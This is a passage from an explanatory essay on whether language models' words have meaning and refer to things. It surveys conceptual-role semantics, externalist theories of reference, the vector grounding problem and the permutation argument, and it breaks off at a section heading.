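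They concede part of this. In their view, reference is an optional aspect of a word's role that, like colour, matters for some concepts and not others. The octopus lacks some aspects of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, and they compare it to people who don't know that water is H₂O. "Water" meant something before anyone knew its chemistry, and the discovery enriched an existing concept. On this account, meaning comes in degrees, and a camera would give a language model more of it. But the comparison understates what the octopus lacks, because people who knew no chemistry could still find water when they were thirsty.

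### What a learner must work out to predict text

Even if meaning is conceptual role, a model still has to get the roles from its training text. Piantadosi and Hill think it can, because human concepts shaped that text. Similarly, an astronomer can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity produced that movement. They also cite a 1980 result about dynamical systems, which change over time according to fixed rules. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several changing quantities from a record of just one. By analogy, they find it plausible that a learner could infer some properties of meaning from text. No theorem establishes that language is a system of this kind, but they think the result at least shows that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover.

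Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) go further in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* A model can learn that "morning" often follows "Good" by doing little more than counting. But they argue that a large enough model can get good at predicting text about everything from recipes to scientific findings only by learning the structure that produced the text, including causal links between events. The result, in their view, is a compressed model of the world as people see it.

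They think language is especially good for this because earlier speakers developed many abstractions that later speakers can learn through words. Few people, if any, could invent number words on their own, yet children readily learn them along with the rest of the language. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live in a society that counts. A vocabulary contains thousands of such abstractions, and a model that learns to use the words well picks up the distinctions they encode.

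The weak point in this argument is the step from predicting text well to having a model of the world. Training rewards whatever lowers the error, so a shortcut that works on most text is rewarded as much as an understanding of causes. Lupyan and colleagues say the most direct test of whether language is special would be to compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They predict, but have not shown, that networks trained without language would struggle more with distinctively human abilities, such as reasoning by analogy.

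A related experiment gives a better idea of how much information the relations between words contain. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in ordinary passages with random nonsense. They kept the word order, endings such as "-ing", and small words such as "the" and "if". Then they asked language models to translate the result into English. Given "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", a model recovered the original sentence, "He dragged a spare chair".

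With longer passages, the models recovered some details and got others wrong. One passage was a sports story published on the day of the test, so it couldn't have been in the training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that a player "had 88 receptions for 884 yards", helped by the numbers, which the researchers had left in place, but it replaced the Steelers with the Giants and the Dolphins with the Eagles. Another was a Reddit post asking whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 produced a post asking whether the flavouring MSG was safe to eat in the United States. When the researchers put back only the word "Netherlands", the new translation was very close to the original, except that it mistook pork for beef.

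In the football story, the surrounding words were enough to show that a nonsense word named a team, but not which team. That is roughly the difference between conceptual role and reference. A short passage contains far fewer relations between words than a whole corpus, so this result doesn't prove that text can't convey reference. The experiment also doesn't show a model learning meanings from nothing, because the models had already been trained on English, including a great deal of text about football.

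### Did language ever need the world?

The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), draws a much stronger conclusion from the models' success. He imagines archaeologists who dig up clay tablets in a lost language and find an algorithm that predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. They would still want to know what the symbols meant. He says a language model is in the same position with the text of the internet. It has learned that "red" appears near "orange", "blood" and "firetruck", and it can talk without knowing anything about redness.

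Barenholtz concludes that language works by producing its own continuations and doesn't need grounding in the world, and that this is the best available explanation of how language works in people too. He calls this property autogeneration. In the abstract of the Wolfram Institute talk *Nature's Memory*, he defines it as the property of a system "whose internal structure encodes its own rules of continuation".

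Lupyan and colleagues also start from the fact that text is predictable, but they attribute this to order in the world that people write about. Their explanation is better. "Firetruck" appears near "red" because many firetrucks are red and people have seen them. A model can use that pattern without seeing anything. This shows that a system can continue text without grounding once the text exists, but not that the pattern would exist if nobody had ever dealt with red things.

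The inference from models to people is also doubtful. A person who says "The coffee is cold" has usually just tasted it, however a model arrives at the same words. Barenholtz also counts coordinated human action among the effects of language. If a customer asks for coffee and the waiter brings it, the word has guided the waiter to a particular kind of drink. We can't explain how it did so without referring to the drink as well as to other words.

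### Mathematics as the favourable case

The view that a word's meaning is entirely its conceptual role is most plausible in pure mathematics. Nobody has seen a prime number, and someone who could prove everything provable about primes would not seem to be missing anything about what "prime" means. Computers can also check mathematical inferences.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes. He found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The title of Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)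 ironically uses a dismissive phrase from 2021 that likens language models to parrots stringing words together by chance.

A proof that only mimicked how mathematicians write would fail when checked, because every line has to follow from what came before. Writing a proof that passes therefore requires a remarkable command of the inferential relations between mathematical terms.

It is harder to say how much of that command was Claude's. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work extensively over months. Leo Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between this work and the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

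None of this tests words for physical things. A system could get every line of the proof right and still be unable to tell coffee from gravel. Software could confirm that the code proved a particular formal statement, but no proof checker could determine whether the statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had to vet that. They could do so by comparing one description with another because the subject was pure mathematics, whereas checking the meaning of "coconut" would eventually require someone to look at a coconut.

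Claude isn't a text-only model either, since it accepts images. Like other chatbots, it also had further training after it learned to predict text. Images probably contributed little to a proof in number theory, but the later training may have contributed a lot. So the proof is good evidence that a language model can master inferential relations, but weaker evidence that predicting text was enough to teach them.

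### Explaining words with more words

Harnad's complaint about the Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary applies to the short-arm version of the theory. If "aunt" depends on "sister", and "sister" on "parent", the explanation seems to stay within a circle of words. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the complaint more rudely, comparing the computer-inspired version of the theory to treating directions for looking up "Napoleon won at Waterloo" in the New York Public Library as the sentence's meaning, even though following them would lead only to more words and not to Napoleon himself.

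Block answers that a word's role is something beyond the word itself, and is at least part of its meaning. The dictionary learner goes in circles because they are looking for definitions. A physics student also faces a circle of terms, but can learn to use "force" and "mass" together without defining either. This is a good reply about conceptual role, and it applies to language models too, since they learn words from use. To explain how "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon, however, Block relies on causal chains that reach outside the thinker, or on a separate theory of reference. Relations among words don't supply either by themselves.

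The theory risks a different kind of circularity as an explanation of what meaning is. The philosopher Donald Davidson objected that "meaning is use" is empty until someone specifies which use, and that any helpful way of specifying it is circular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word "bachelor" to illustrate the difficulty. According to the theory, someone who understands the word is disposed to infer "He is a bachelor" from "He is an unmarried man". But they might not draw the inference if they wanted to confuse someone, or thought that the man had married in the meantime. To rule out such cases, the theory has to describe ideal conditions, which is hard to do without relying on the idea of meaning.

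Language models partly solve this problem, because training sets the relations between a model's internal states by arithmetic, and those relations can be described without mentioning meaning. But the relations include errors. Block mentions people who mistake coyotes for dogs, and the internet contains many worse mistakes. If every association counts, then the myth that goldfish forget everything within seconds is part of what "goldfish" means. If only correct associations count, the theory needs a standard of correctness, and the statistics of the text don't show which associations meet it.

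### Whether two people can mean the same thing

If every inference a person draws with a word contributes to its meaning, then no two people mean quite the same thing by any word, because no two people have all the same beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* describes some consequences. Two people couldn't disagree over whether dogs make good pets, because they would mean different things by "dog" and "pet". Learning that there were four elephants in the Seattle Zoo would change what someone meant by "elephant".

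One way out is to say that only some inferences belong to a word's meaning. Block, *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, gives the example that "chase" might mean "try to catch", whatever else people believe about chasing. People with very different theories could then mean the same thing by the word. But this requires separating the inferences that make up a meaning from those that merely express beliefs, and many philosophers have doubted that anyone can do this since the American philosopher W. V. Quine attacked the distinction in the 1950s.

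Another reply is that people need only mean similar things by a word, but it is hard to say what makes two meanings similar. A husband and wife might mean nearly the same thing by "cat" because they both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets. But this explanation assumes that they already share the meanings of "mammal" and "pet", which is what the theory put in doubt.

Language models have given the theory a way to measure similarity in meaning, which it lacked. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, measure it by distances between words, without counting shared beliefs. They built a small model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but only about 5,300 different ones. The word closest to "know" was "understand", and "see", "think" and "feel" were also near it. Two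 models can be compared by which words are neighbours in each, even if the numbers they assign to each word are completely different.

They then tested how unstable such meanings are by adding text, starting with a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words and later using a much larger model built from Wikipedia and a philosophy encyclopedia. New text shifted the distances between words, but frequent and consistently used words shifted less, and the shifts shrank as the body of text grew. One new fact about elephants would therefore barely change the meaning of "elephant". For common words, this largely answers the worry about communication. However, the method relies on spelling to match words between the two models, which isn't possible when the two speakers use different languages.

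Rare words and names are harder for this view to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Omaha. A person who has never been there may share hardly any beliefs about it with someone who grew up there, so the name has very different connections for each of them. They can still talk about Omaha, and if they disagree about its population, at most one of them is right. Similarity of role can't explain this. The simplest explanation is that both use the name for the same city, and the person who has never been there can do so because others in their community already do.

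## The case that models inherit reference from human speakers

Externalism is the philosophical view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as where the word came from and how other people use it. On this view, a stranger to Omaha can refer to the city because other people already do. A language model also gets its words from people, so if externalism is right, its words might refer to things for much the same reason.

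### How a name reaches people who know little about its bearer

The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that speakers can use a name to refer to someone even if their beliefs don't single that person out. Someone who has overheard the name of the physicist Richard Feynman may know only that he was a physicist, which doesn't distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann. They may not remember where they heard the name. If they say that Feynman was born in France, they have still said something false about Feynman.

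Kripke's explanation is a chain of use. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who mention him to others, and the name spreads to people who will never meet him. Each use goes back through earlier ones to the original naming, or "baptism", and refers to the person who was named. Kripke adds that anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from did, a condition that has become important in the debate about language models. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to their pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor.

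In the 1970s Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, made a similar case for words such as "elm" and "beech". Many people can't tell the two trees apart. Yet if one of these people points to an elm and says "That's a beech", they are wrong. When they say "beech", the word refers to beeches because they rely on experts who can recognise one. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

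What a word refers to depends on its speakers' surroundings as well as on experts. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for.

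Putnam also described an ant that crawls across sand and happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. Few people would say that the ant has depicted him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* explains that Putnam held that a term refers to an object only if the two have an appropriate causal connection, and a chance resemblance isn't one. A language model's sentences might fail to refer, like the ant's line, or they might refer, like a remark about Feynman from someone who barely knows who he was.

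### A message about Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the second comparison may well be the right one. In their example, Luke, who has never heard of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this news to a friend, but it was Kurt Gödel who proved it. Luke's message is false because "Peano" in it refers to Peano, even though Luke knows almost nothing about him. If the name referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true.

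Now suppose a language model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. The usual objection is that the model receives only form, and form doesn't determine what a word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people wrote the training text with words that already referred to things, so the text is more than a set of shapes. Luke can't see that history of use in the letters on his screen any more than the model can. If the history is still enough for Luke's words to refer, it might be enough for the model's words too.

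The octopus learned "coconut" from two people who used the word for coconuts, so the word may refer to coconuts when the octopus sends it down the cable, even though the octopus couldn't pick one out. Bender and Koller's main claim could still be true, because it was about what a learner can work out from form. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the learner's words refer, and a word can refer to something its user can't identify, as when someone who can't recognize a beech talks about beeches.

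Much then depends on whether a model belongs to the community that uses the word. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled this. They point out that chatbots converse in fairly ordinary ways, and that a model should be able to learn the inferences people expect of a speaker, such as inferring "This is a tree" from "This is an elm". They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy had joined their community and could refer to Peano.

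The example makes it hard to insist that isolation from the world prevents reference. But Izzy is human, and anyone who reads his plea will assume he means it. The dispute is over whether a language model can mean anything in that way.

### Whether referring takes an intention

Kripke's aardvark example raises an obvious difficulty. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that Kripke's chain is held together by each speaker's intention to keep the reference they received. Without those intentions, only a history of use is left. Ostertag calls the view that this history is enough to fix reference "naive externalism", and argues that it can't explain even ordinary words. Suppose "water" refers to H₂O because H₂O figures in the word's history. Oxygen also figures in that history, because it is present wherever H₂O is, so the history can't explain why "water" doesn't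 refer to oxygen. Relying on experts doesn't solve the problem, because chemists use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment.

This is a good objection to history as a complete theory of reference, but a weaker objection to the idea that models inherit reference. People could have used whatever beliefs and intentions it takes to settle that "water" means the liquid and not one of its elements, long before any model read the word. The model would only have to pass the word on. Ostertag's point about Kripke's links is more serious because it concerns how words are passed on. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had the right intentions, or if Kripke was wrong to require them, but doubts either is true.

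Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the intention would have to be an implicit one to use the word as others do. If it were an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, Luke would have referred to Gödel. It also can't require explicit thoughts about linguistic communities, since small children refer to things without having any. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an implicit intention, and warn against demanding more of a model than of a child.

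Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that speakers often need a more specific intention than to speak like everyone else. Someone who says "A bat is stuck in the window" must intend to talk about either the animal or the sports equipment, and the general intention doesn't settle which. If the speaker meant the animal and the thing in the window is a cricket bat, what they said was false, however their listeners understood it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model can't have even an implicit intention of this kind, partly because it represents "bat" by the same list of numbers in both senses.

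That is true only of the numbers a model starts with for each word. Attention then adjusts them to the context, so the word "bat" gets different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that training only teaches a model to predict tokens, so any intentions it had would be about tokens. They are inferring what the finished network does from its training objective, a step Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Models may still lack intentions, but these two arguments don't establish that.

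If models lack them, readers must be supplying the meaning. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant, and in effect pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn true things from it.

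### Reference without a speaker

Some philosophers think reference doesn't require intention. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that a photocopied page of a biography refers to Shakespeare although the photocopier intends nothing, and would do so even if the page had blown into a faulty machine and been copied by accident. They call this derivative reference, and argue that new sentences can have it too.

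A program could take a sentence from its data and replace the name in it with another name from the data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which perhaps nobody had ever written. The sentence is false, but it is about Obama. The name comes from writing about him, and the grammar comes from the original sentence. If a program instead strings words together at random, each word may still refer, but any sentence they form is an accident, like the ant's picture.

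Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy has meaning only when copying preserves the meaning of the original, and that language models aren't copiers. Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a harder case, in which a model makes up a name and uses it for something equally new. No chain in the training text leads from that name to that thing, so the model can't have inherited the reference. They take such cases as evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least for anyone who gives some credence to the theory that having these states just means behaving in ways that the states explain well. Someone who rejects that theory can say that the new names don't refer.

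Names that many people share are also a problem. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a word used by an AI system can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received under that word in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the training text using that name is about the boxer Muhammad Ali, then on their proposal a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to any account based only on training data, because the chatbot got the customer's name from the conversation.

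### The internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject much of the externalist framework. They are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in the minds of speakers and listeners. In their view, people refer to things by using words, but the words themselves don't refer to anything. If ants happened to spell out Luke's sentence in the sand, a reader would receive the same kind of marks as from Luke. Baggio and Murphy say the difference is that the reader suspects an intention behind Luke's.

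But Luke's message would be false even if his friend thought a glitch in the phone had produced it, so the difference can't depend only on what the reader thinks. It could depend on Luke's intention to tell his friend something. If so, the disagreement is again about whether a model can intend anything.

Their objection about scope is stronger. Externalists mostly discuss names and words for natural kinds, such as water and elms. It is much less clear what a chain of use for "democracy" or "love" would lead back to. "Here" depends on where the speaker is, and a model has no obvious location, while "us" depends on whom the speaker has in mind. Baggio and Murphy allow at one point that externalist reasoning applies to a narrow class of words, though they later deny that models' words refer at all. Even that class would include "Peano" and "Omaha", and probably "coconut".

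They also imagine a model trained only on ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences, and they think it obvious that such a model would have no philosophical significance, however fluent it was. An externalist can agree, because nobody ever used the ants' marks to talk about anything, whereas people wrote the sentences on Wikipedia to do just that. The example is therefore a better argument for the importance of history than against it.

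Baggio and Murphy acknowledge a practical problem with denying reference. If "Peano" in a chatbot's biography of Peano refers to nobody, it is hard to say that the biography contains errors. They suggest that the text can be about Peano even if the model doesn't refer to him, because it has the same subject matter as it would if a person had written it. This is close to Mandelkern and Linzen's position, since they too ask about the model's words and set aside whether the model itself refers.

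### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the lists of numbers inside a language model can be about things in the world, regardless of how anyone interprets them. They first distinguish five kinds of grounding, because researchers use the word for several different connections.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects, in the case of "dog" |
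|---|---|
| Referential | an internal representation of dogs with actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | the word with a sensory representation, such as a mental image of a dog |
| Relational | the word with other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | two speakers' uses of the word, which they adjust until they understand each other |
| Epistemic | the word with stored information, such as a database of facts about dogs |

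Only referential grounding connects representations to something other than more representations. A mental image of a dog is itself a representation, and something must make it an image of dogs. The same goes for other words, another speaker's ideas and the entries in a database. They allow one exception, for words such as "and", whose meaning may be nothing more than their inferential role. They conclude that Harnad's solution, which connects symbols to the senses, doesn't solve his own problem. Harnad could answer that his learner deals with real horses and finds out when it has made a mistake. But then those dealings and corrections would be what ground the symbol, and a stored picture of a horse would not be enough.

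Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for referential grounding from theories that philosophers developed mainly for brains. The first is causal and requires that an internal state carry information about a thing, as smoke does about fire, and that the system use that information. This can't be sufficient, because causes are everywhere and because representations can be wrong, which smoke as a sign of fire cannot be.

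The second condition, which allows for error, is that the state must have the function of carrying the information. It gets this function from a history of selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped animals with hearts to survive and reproduce. Likewise, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. When an optical illusion activates them where there is no edge, they misrepresent what is there.

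Language models meet the causal condition fairly easily. Dogs affect people, people write about dogs, and the writing affects the model's weights. This connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, which they know about only from what others have said or written.

The selection condition is harder to meet, because a prediction succeeds when it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. Their main answer is human feedback. Suppose that judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the chosen answers more probable. Asked about the capital of Australia, they choose "Canberra" over "Sydney" because Canberra is the capital. Internal states that help to produce the right answer become established because they track that fact, and so they acquire the function of tracking it. If the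 model later gets a capital wrong, it has misrepresented something, but it can make many such mistakes and still meet the condition.

However, a model that learns from human feedback isn't learning from text alone. This argument might show that a chatbot's internal states refer to things, but it can't show the same for a model trained only on text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière have a second, more tentative argument for that case. People can describe one situation in a huge number of ways, so a model may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Their clearest example is a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from records of games. Researchers found that it represented the board internally, and that changing this representation changed its predictions to match. But Othello has fixed rules and a small board,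 and most writing is about much messier things. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that prediction may be enough in limited domains.

### Objections to selection as the source of reference

Grindrod objects that feedback makes fairly small changes to a model that already writes impressively, and that it would be odd if those changes determined whether its text was about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that feedback doesn't have to explain why the model writes well, because a complex system could produce impressive results without having internal states that represent the world, and simple animals do have such states.

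Their reply is consistent, but it has a strange consequence. Suppose someone fills a new network with random weights that happen to match a finished chatbot's exactly. The two would behave identically, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that nothing in the new network would represent anything, because it has no history. Even brief training would start to change that. Externalists have long accepted similar consequences for people, but anyone who wants "refers" to help explain what a model can do will find this one hard to accept.

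Another worry is that judges reward answers that seem true to them. If they believe the myth that goldfish have very short memories, their feedback will favour states that track popular opinion about goldfish. The theory can still hold if judges are right often enough for accuracy to explain which states become established. But reference then depends on how good the feedback was on each subject, and Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to areas where the feedback emphasised accuracy.

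On their account, a camera or a body also matters less than many people expect. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, uses a language model to break an instruction into steps. Because the robot's successes and failures never alter the model, attaching the robot doesn't change what the model's states refer to. Their later blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem* contrasts such systems with newer ones whose training connects perception and action to success, which can give internal states new functions. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reach a similar conclusion about intelligence, and cite human feedback as a way for a system without a body to learn which results are better.

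### Is text only form?

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that human writing is more than form, because people's dealings with the world shape how they use words, and those patterns remain in the text. Rhee accepts the externalist chain of use but considers it insufficient because it doesn't explain how a model tells Paris in France from Paris in Texas. That takes what Rhee calls a referential profile, the pattern of descriptions, inferences, distinctions and corrections that lets people settle on one of the two cities. A person's profile also includes memories and perceptions, which a model lacks. But training can turn the part that appears in text into numerical relations that affect what the model writes next.

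This fills a gap, since "Paris" has a different history in each case and something must select the right one. However, the patterns a model finds in text are largely the same thing as conceptual role, and they would be the same on a Twin Earth with its own Paris. A model's "Paris" refers to the city on this planet because people here wrote the text, so the profile can't replace the history. Rhee claims only a derivative kind of reference for models and doesn't think they refer as people do.

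Bender and Koller could agree that text is full of traces of the world and still ask how a learner could work out what caused those traces. Putnam himself argued that structure alone can't determine what words refer to.

### Referring to something and knowing little about it

Externalism makes reference easy, so we learn very little about what a model knows by establishing that its words refer. Luke refers to Peano even though the only substantial thing he believes about him is false. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model could be totally incompetent in a subject while its words still referred to the things in it. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand anything either, just as the cells that detect edges have no knowledge of edges.

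In their blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they add that a model's internal states might track features of the world that match no human concept. For example, a model's word "beech" could refer to beeches because foresters and botanists wrote the text it was trained on, even if its internal states grouped trees in a way no forester would recognise.

A person who can't tell a beech from an elm can ask someone who can and then go and look at the trees, whereas a text-only model can only get more text about them. Where the model got the word "beech" doesn't affect how much it could learn about beeches from that text.

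## How far the structure of text can fix what words refer to

If externalists are right, a text-only model's words refer to things because people's words already did. That leaves open whether a model could learn what words refer to from patterns in text alone. An argument from the 1920s suggests that it couldn't, however much text it was trained on.

### The permutation argument

Suppose someone knows that the sentences "wolves eat deer" and "deer eat grass" are true, but not what any of the words mean. An interpretation assigns each word something to stand for, and they look for one that makes both sentences true. The usual interpretation works, but so does one in which "wolves", "deer" and "grass" refer to the numbers 3, 2 and 1, and "eat" means "is one more than". The sentences then mean that 3 is one more than 2 and that 2 is one more than 1, which are both true.

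Another wrong interpretation uses only the same animals and plants. In it, "wolves" refers to grass, "grass" refers to wolves, and "eat" means "feed". Then "wolves eat deer" means that grass feeds deer, and "deer eat grass" means that deer feed wolves. Both are true. "Grass eats wolves" is false on all three interpretations.

The general recipe for this is to shuffle the things in the world in any way, writing p(x) for the thing that takes the place of x. Every name that referred to x now refers to p(x), and every relation word that applied to x and y now applies to p(x) and p(y). All sentences keep their truth values, because the names and relation words have changed in the same way. More text doesn't help fix what the words refer to, because if it includes "wolves howl", then "howl" now applies to whatever has replaced the wolves.

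In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman uses a version of this argument against Bertrand Russell, who had claimed that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman illustrates shared structure with a group of people, some of whom know each other. A drawing with a dot for each person and a line between any two who are acquainted has the same structure as the group, though dots are nothing like people. He objects that any collection with enough members can have any structure, since there is always some relation among the members that produces it. Someone who learned only that the world had a certain structure would therefore learn little more than how many things were in it.

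Putnam applied a similar argument to language. In *Realism and Reason* (1977), he argued against the view that even an ideal theory, one that passed every test we could set, might be false of a world that exists independently of our descriptions. He replied that some interpretation would make such a theory true. In a later example, he reinterpreted "a cat is on a mat" so that, whenever a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. With suitable rules for the remaining cases, the sentence is true in exactly the same possible situations as before. So even a learner who knew in which possible situations the sentence was true couldn't tell from this that "cat" referred to cats.

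### Ruling out the odd interpretations

Interpreting "cat" to refer to cherries in some situations seems like cheating, and the American philosopher David Lewis tried to explain why. He argued that some kinds and relations are more natural than others, and that words refer to the natural ones as far as their use allows. On his view, "cat" refers to cats because being a cat is natural, unlike being a cat in some situations and a cherry in others.

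Newman had already considered a weaker restriction, which bans relations defined merely by listing the things they hold between, and showed that it achieves very little. Suppose four things are named a, α, β and γ, and the structure requires a relation between the first and each of the others. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is such a relation, and it can be defined without listing the pairs. It is trivial, but Newman saw no way to judge which relations were important from their pattern alone.

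Lewis's restriction is stronger, and it rules out the cherry interpretation. It doesn't rule out the reversed food chain, because "feed" is as natural a relation as "eat", so more facts are needed. Given "wolves howl", someone who has swapped wolves and grass can say that "howl" means "is green". Given that wolves and deer have teeth but grass doesn't, they need a property that grass and deer share and wolves lack. They could say that "has teeth" means "gets eaten", but then they also have to reinterpret "dentists treat teeth". After thousands of such facts, every swap needs a long list of special rules, and perhaps only one simple interpretation is left. The others remain possible, but a learner could reject them for the same reason that scientists reject a theory with a separate exception for every observation.

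This reply works well for someone who already knows about wolves, teeth and dentists and only has to match them to the words. A text-only model doesn't start with a set of known things to match. Its training gives it a simple description of how the words are used, which differs from a simple account of what they refer to.

The permutation argument also applies to people, so it proves less about language models than it first seems to. A person's beliefs form a structtoo, which someone could reinterpret in the same way. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thinks Putnam's argument is clearly correct but that it is unclear what it shows. He thinks the paradox disappears once we consider people using their own language, without any need for Lewis's natural kinds. An English speaker doesn't have to choose between cats and cherries before saying "cat". That seems right about speakers, but it is less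 help to a learner trying to decode someone else's language.

Newman's remedy was to allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as two events happening close together. Bender's "toe hold" would serve much the same purpose, since a learner who knew what a few words stood for could reject any interpretation in which they stood for something else.

### A radio with a one-pixel camera

In 2023 Søgaard argued that a machine can probably learn what words refer to from raw text alone. He imagines a radio tuned to a talk station and fitted with a language model and a camera that records one pixel at a time. In the broadcasts, "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts, and "yellow" and "turquoise" in less similar ones. After years of this input, the model has arranged the colour words in much the same way as people perceive the colours. The camera provides a second arrangement,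 of the colours themselves. The radio can then search for the best fit between the two arrangements without being given any pairs of words and colours.

Suppose the words A and B are 1 unit apart, B and C are 2 apart, and A and C are 2.5 apart. If the camera records three colours with the same distances between them, only one of the six ways of pairing words with colours preserves all the distances. But if the words are all 2 units from each other, and so are the colours, all six pairings preserve the distances, so the distances can't show which pairing is right. Søgaard allows for this exception. His argument applies only when the arrangement is lopsided, as it is in human colour perception.

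This is compatible with Newman's objection, which concerned relations about which we know only the pattern. The radio example compares two particular relations, similarity of use and similarity of colour, and works only if they correspond. Søgaard thinks they do because people everywhere talk about the same fairly stable world, which should leave similar patterns in every language and in images. He cites unsupervised translation and partial matches between text models and image models as evidence.

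The claim that text alone is enough is harder to defend. The radio learns from speech how the colour words are arranged, but it can connect "yellow" to the colour only by matching that arrangement with the one it gets from its camera. This is a strong reply to the version of the octopus argument that Søgaard was answering, in which Bender and Koller gave a model text and a pile of photographs without indicating which words went with which photographs. It doesn't answer the version in which the octopus has only the cable. Søgaard's experiment also began with some known pairs of words and images, so it tested an easier task than the radio's.

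He does point out that the octopus is not completely isolated. The man in the Chinese room presumably has a sense of time, so if one phrase arrives almost only in the mornings, he might guess that it means "morning". The octopus could similarly notice which words become common during storms. Each could then link some words to something outside the text, but a model that reads its training text in random order, with no sense of when it was written, could not do even that.

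### When a match counts as being about something

A match between a model's internal states and colours doesn't by itself make those states about colours. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) raises Newman's objection against its own comparison of language models with brain scans. It replies that structural similarities are easy to find, but can give a system's states content if the system uses the relations involved.

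Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a structural match helps a system represent the world only if what the system does depends on the relations inside it, and its success depends on how well those relations match the things outside. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but the frog's brain doesn't represent the asteroids, because the match has no effect on whether the frog's behaviour succeeds.

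Some models seem to meet the first condition. Williams describes an experiment in which researchers took the change that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" inside a model and applied it to other countries. The change often made the right capital more likely, though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

The second condition is harder for a text-only model to meet. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard. A model that still completed "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland, but it would correctly predict what people write, which is what next-token training rewards. Colour words raise the same problem. A model's arrangement of them might match the colours only because it matches the statistics of the words, which match the colours, and those statistics would then explain everything the model got right.

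Williams still takes seriously the possibility that chatbots represent real things, partly because human feedback can reward answers for being true. This argument, like Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of it, doesn't apply to a model trained on text alone.

### A learner that can ask whether two expressions match

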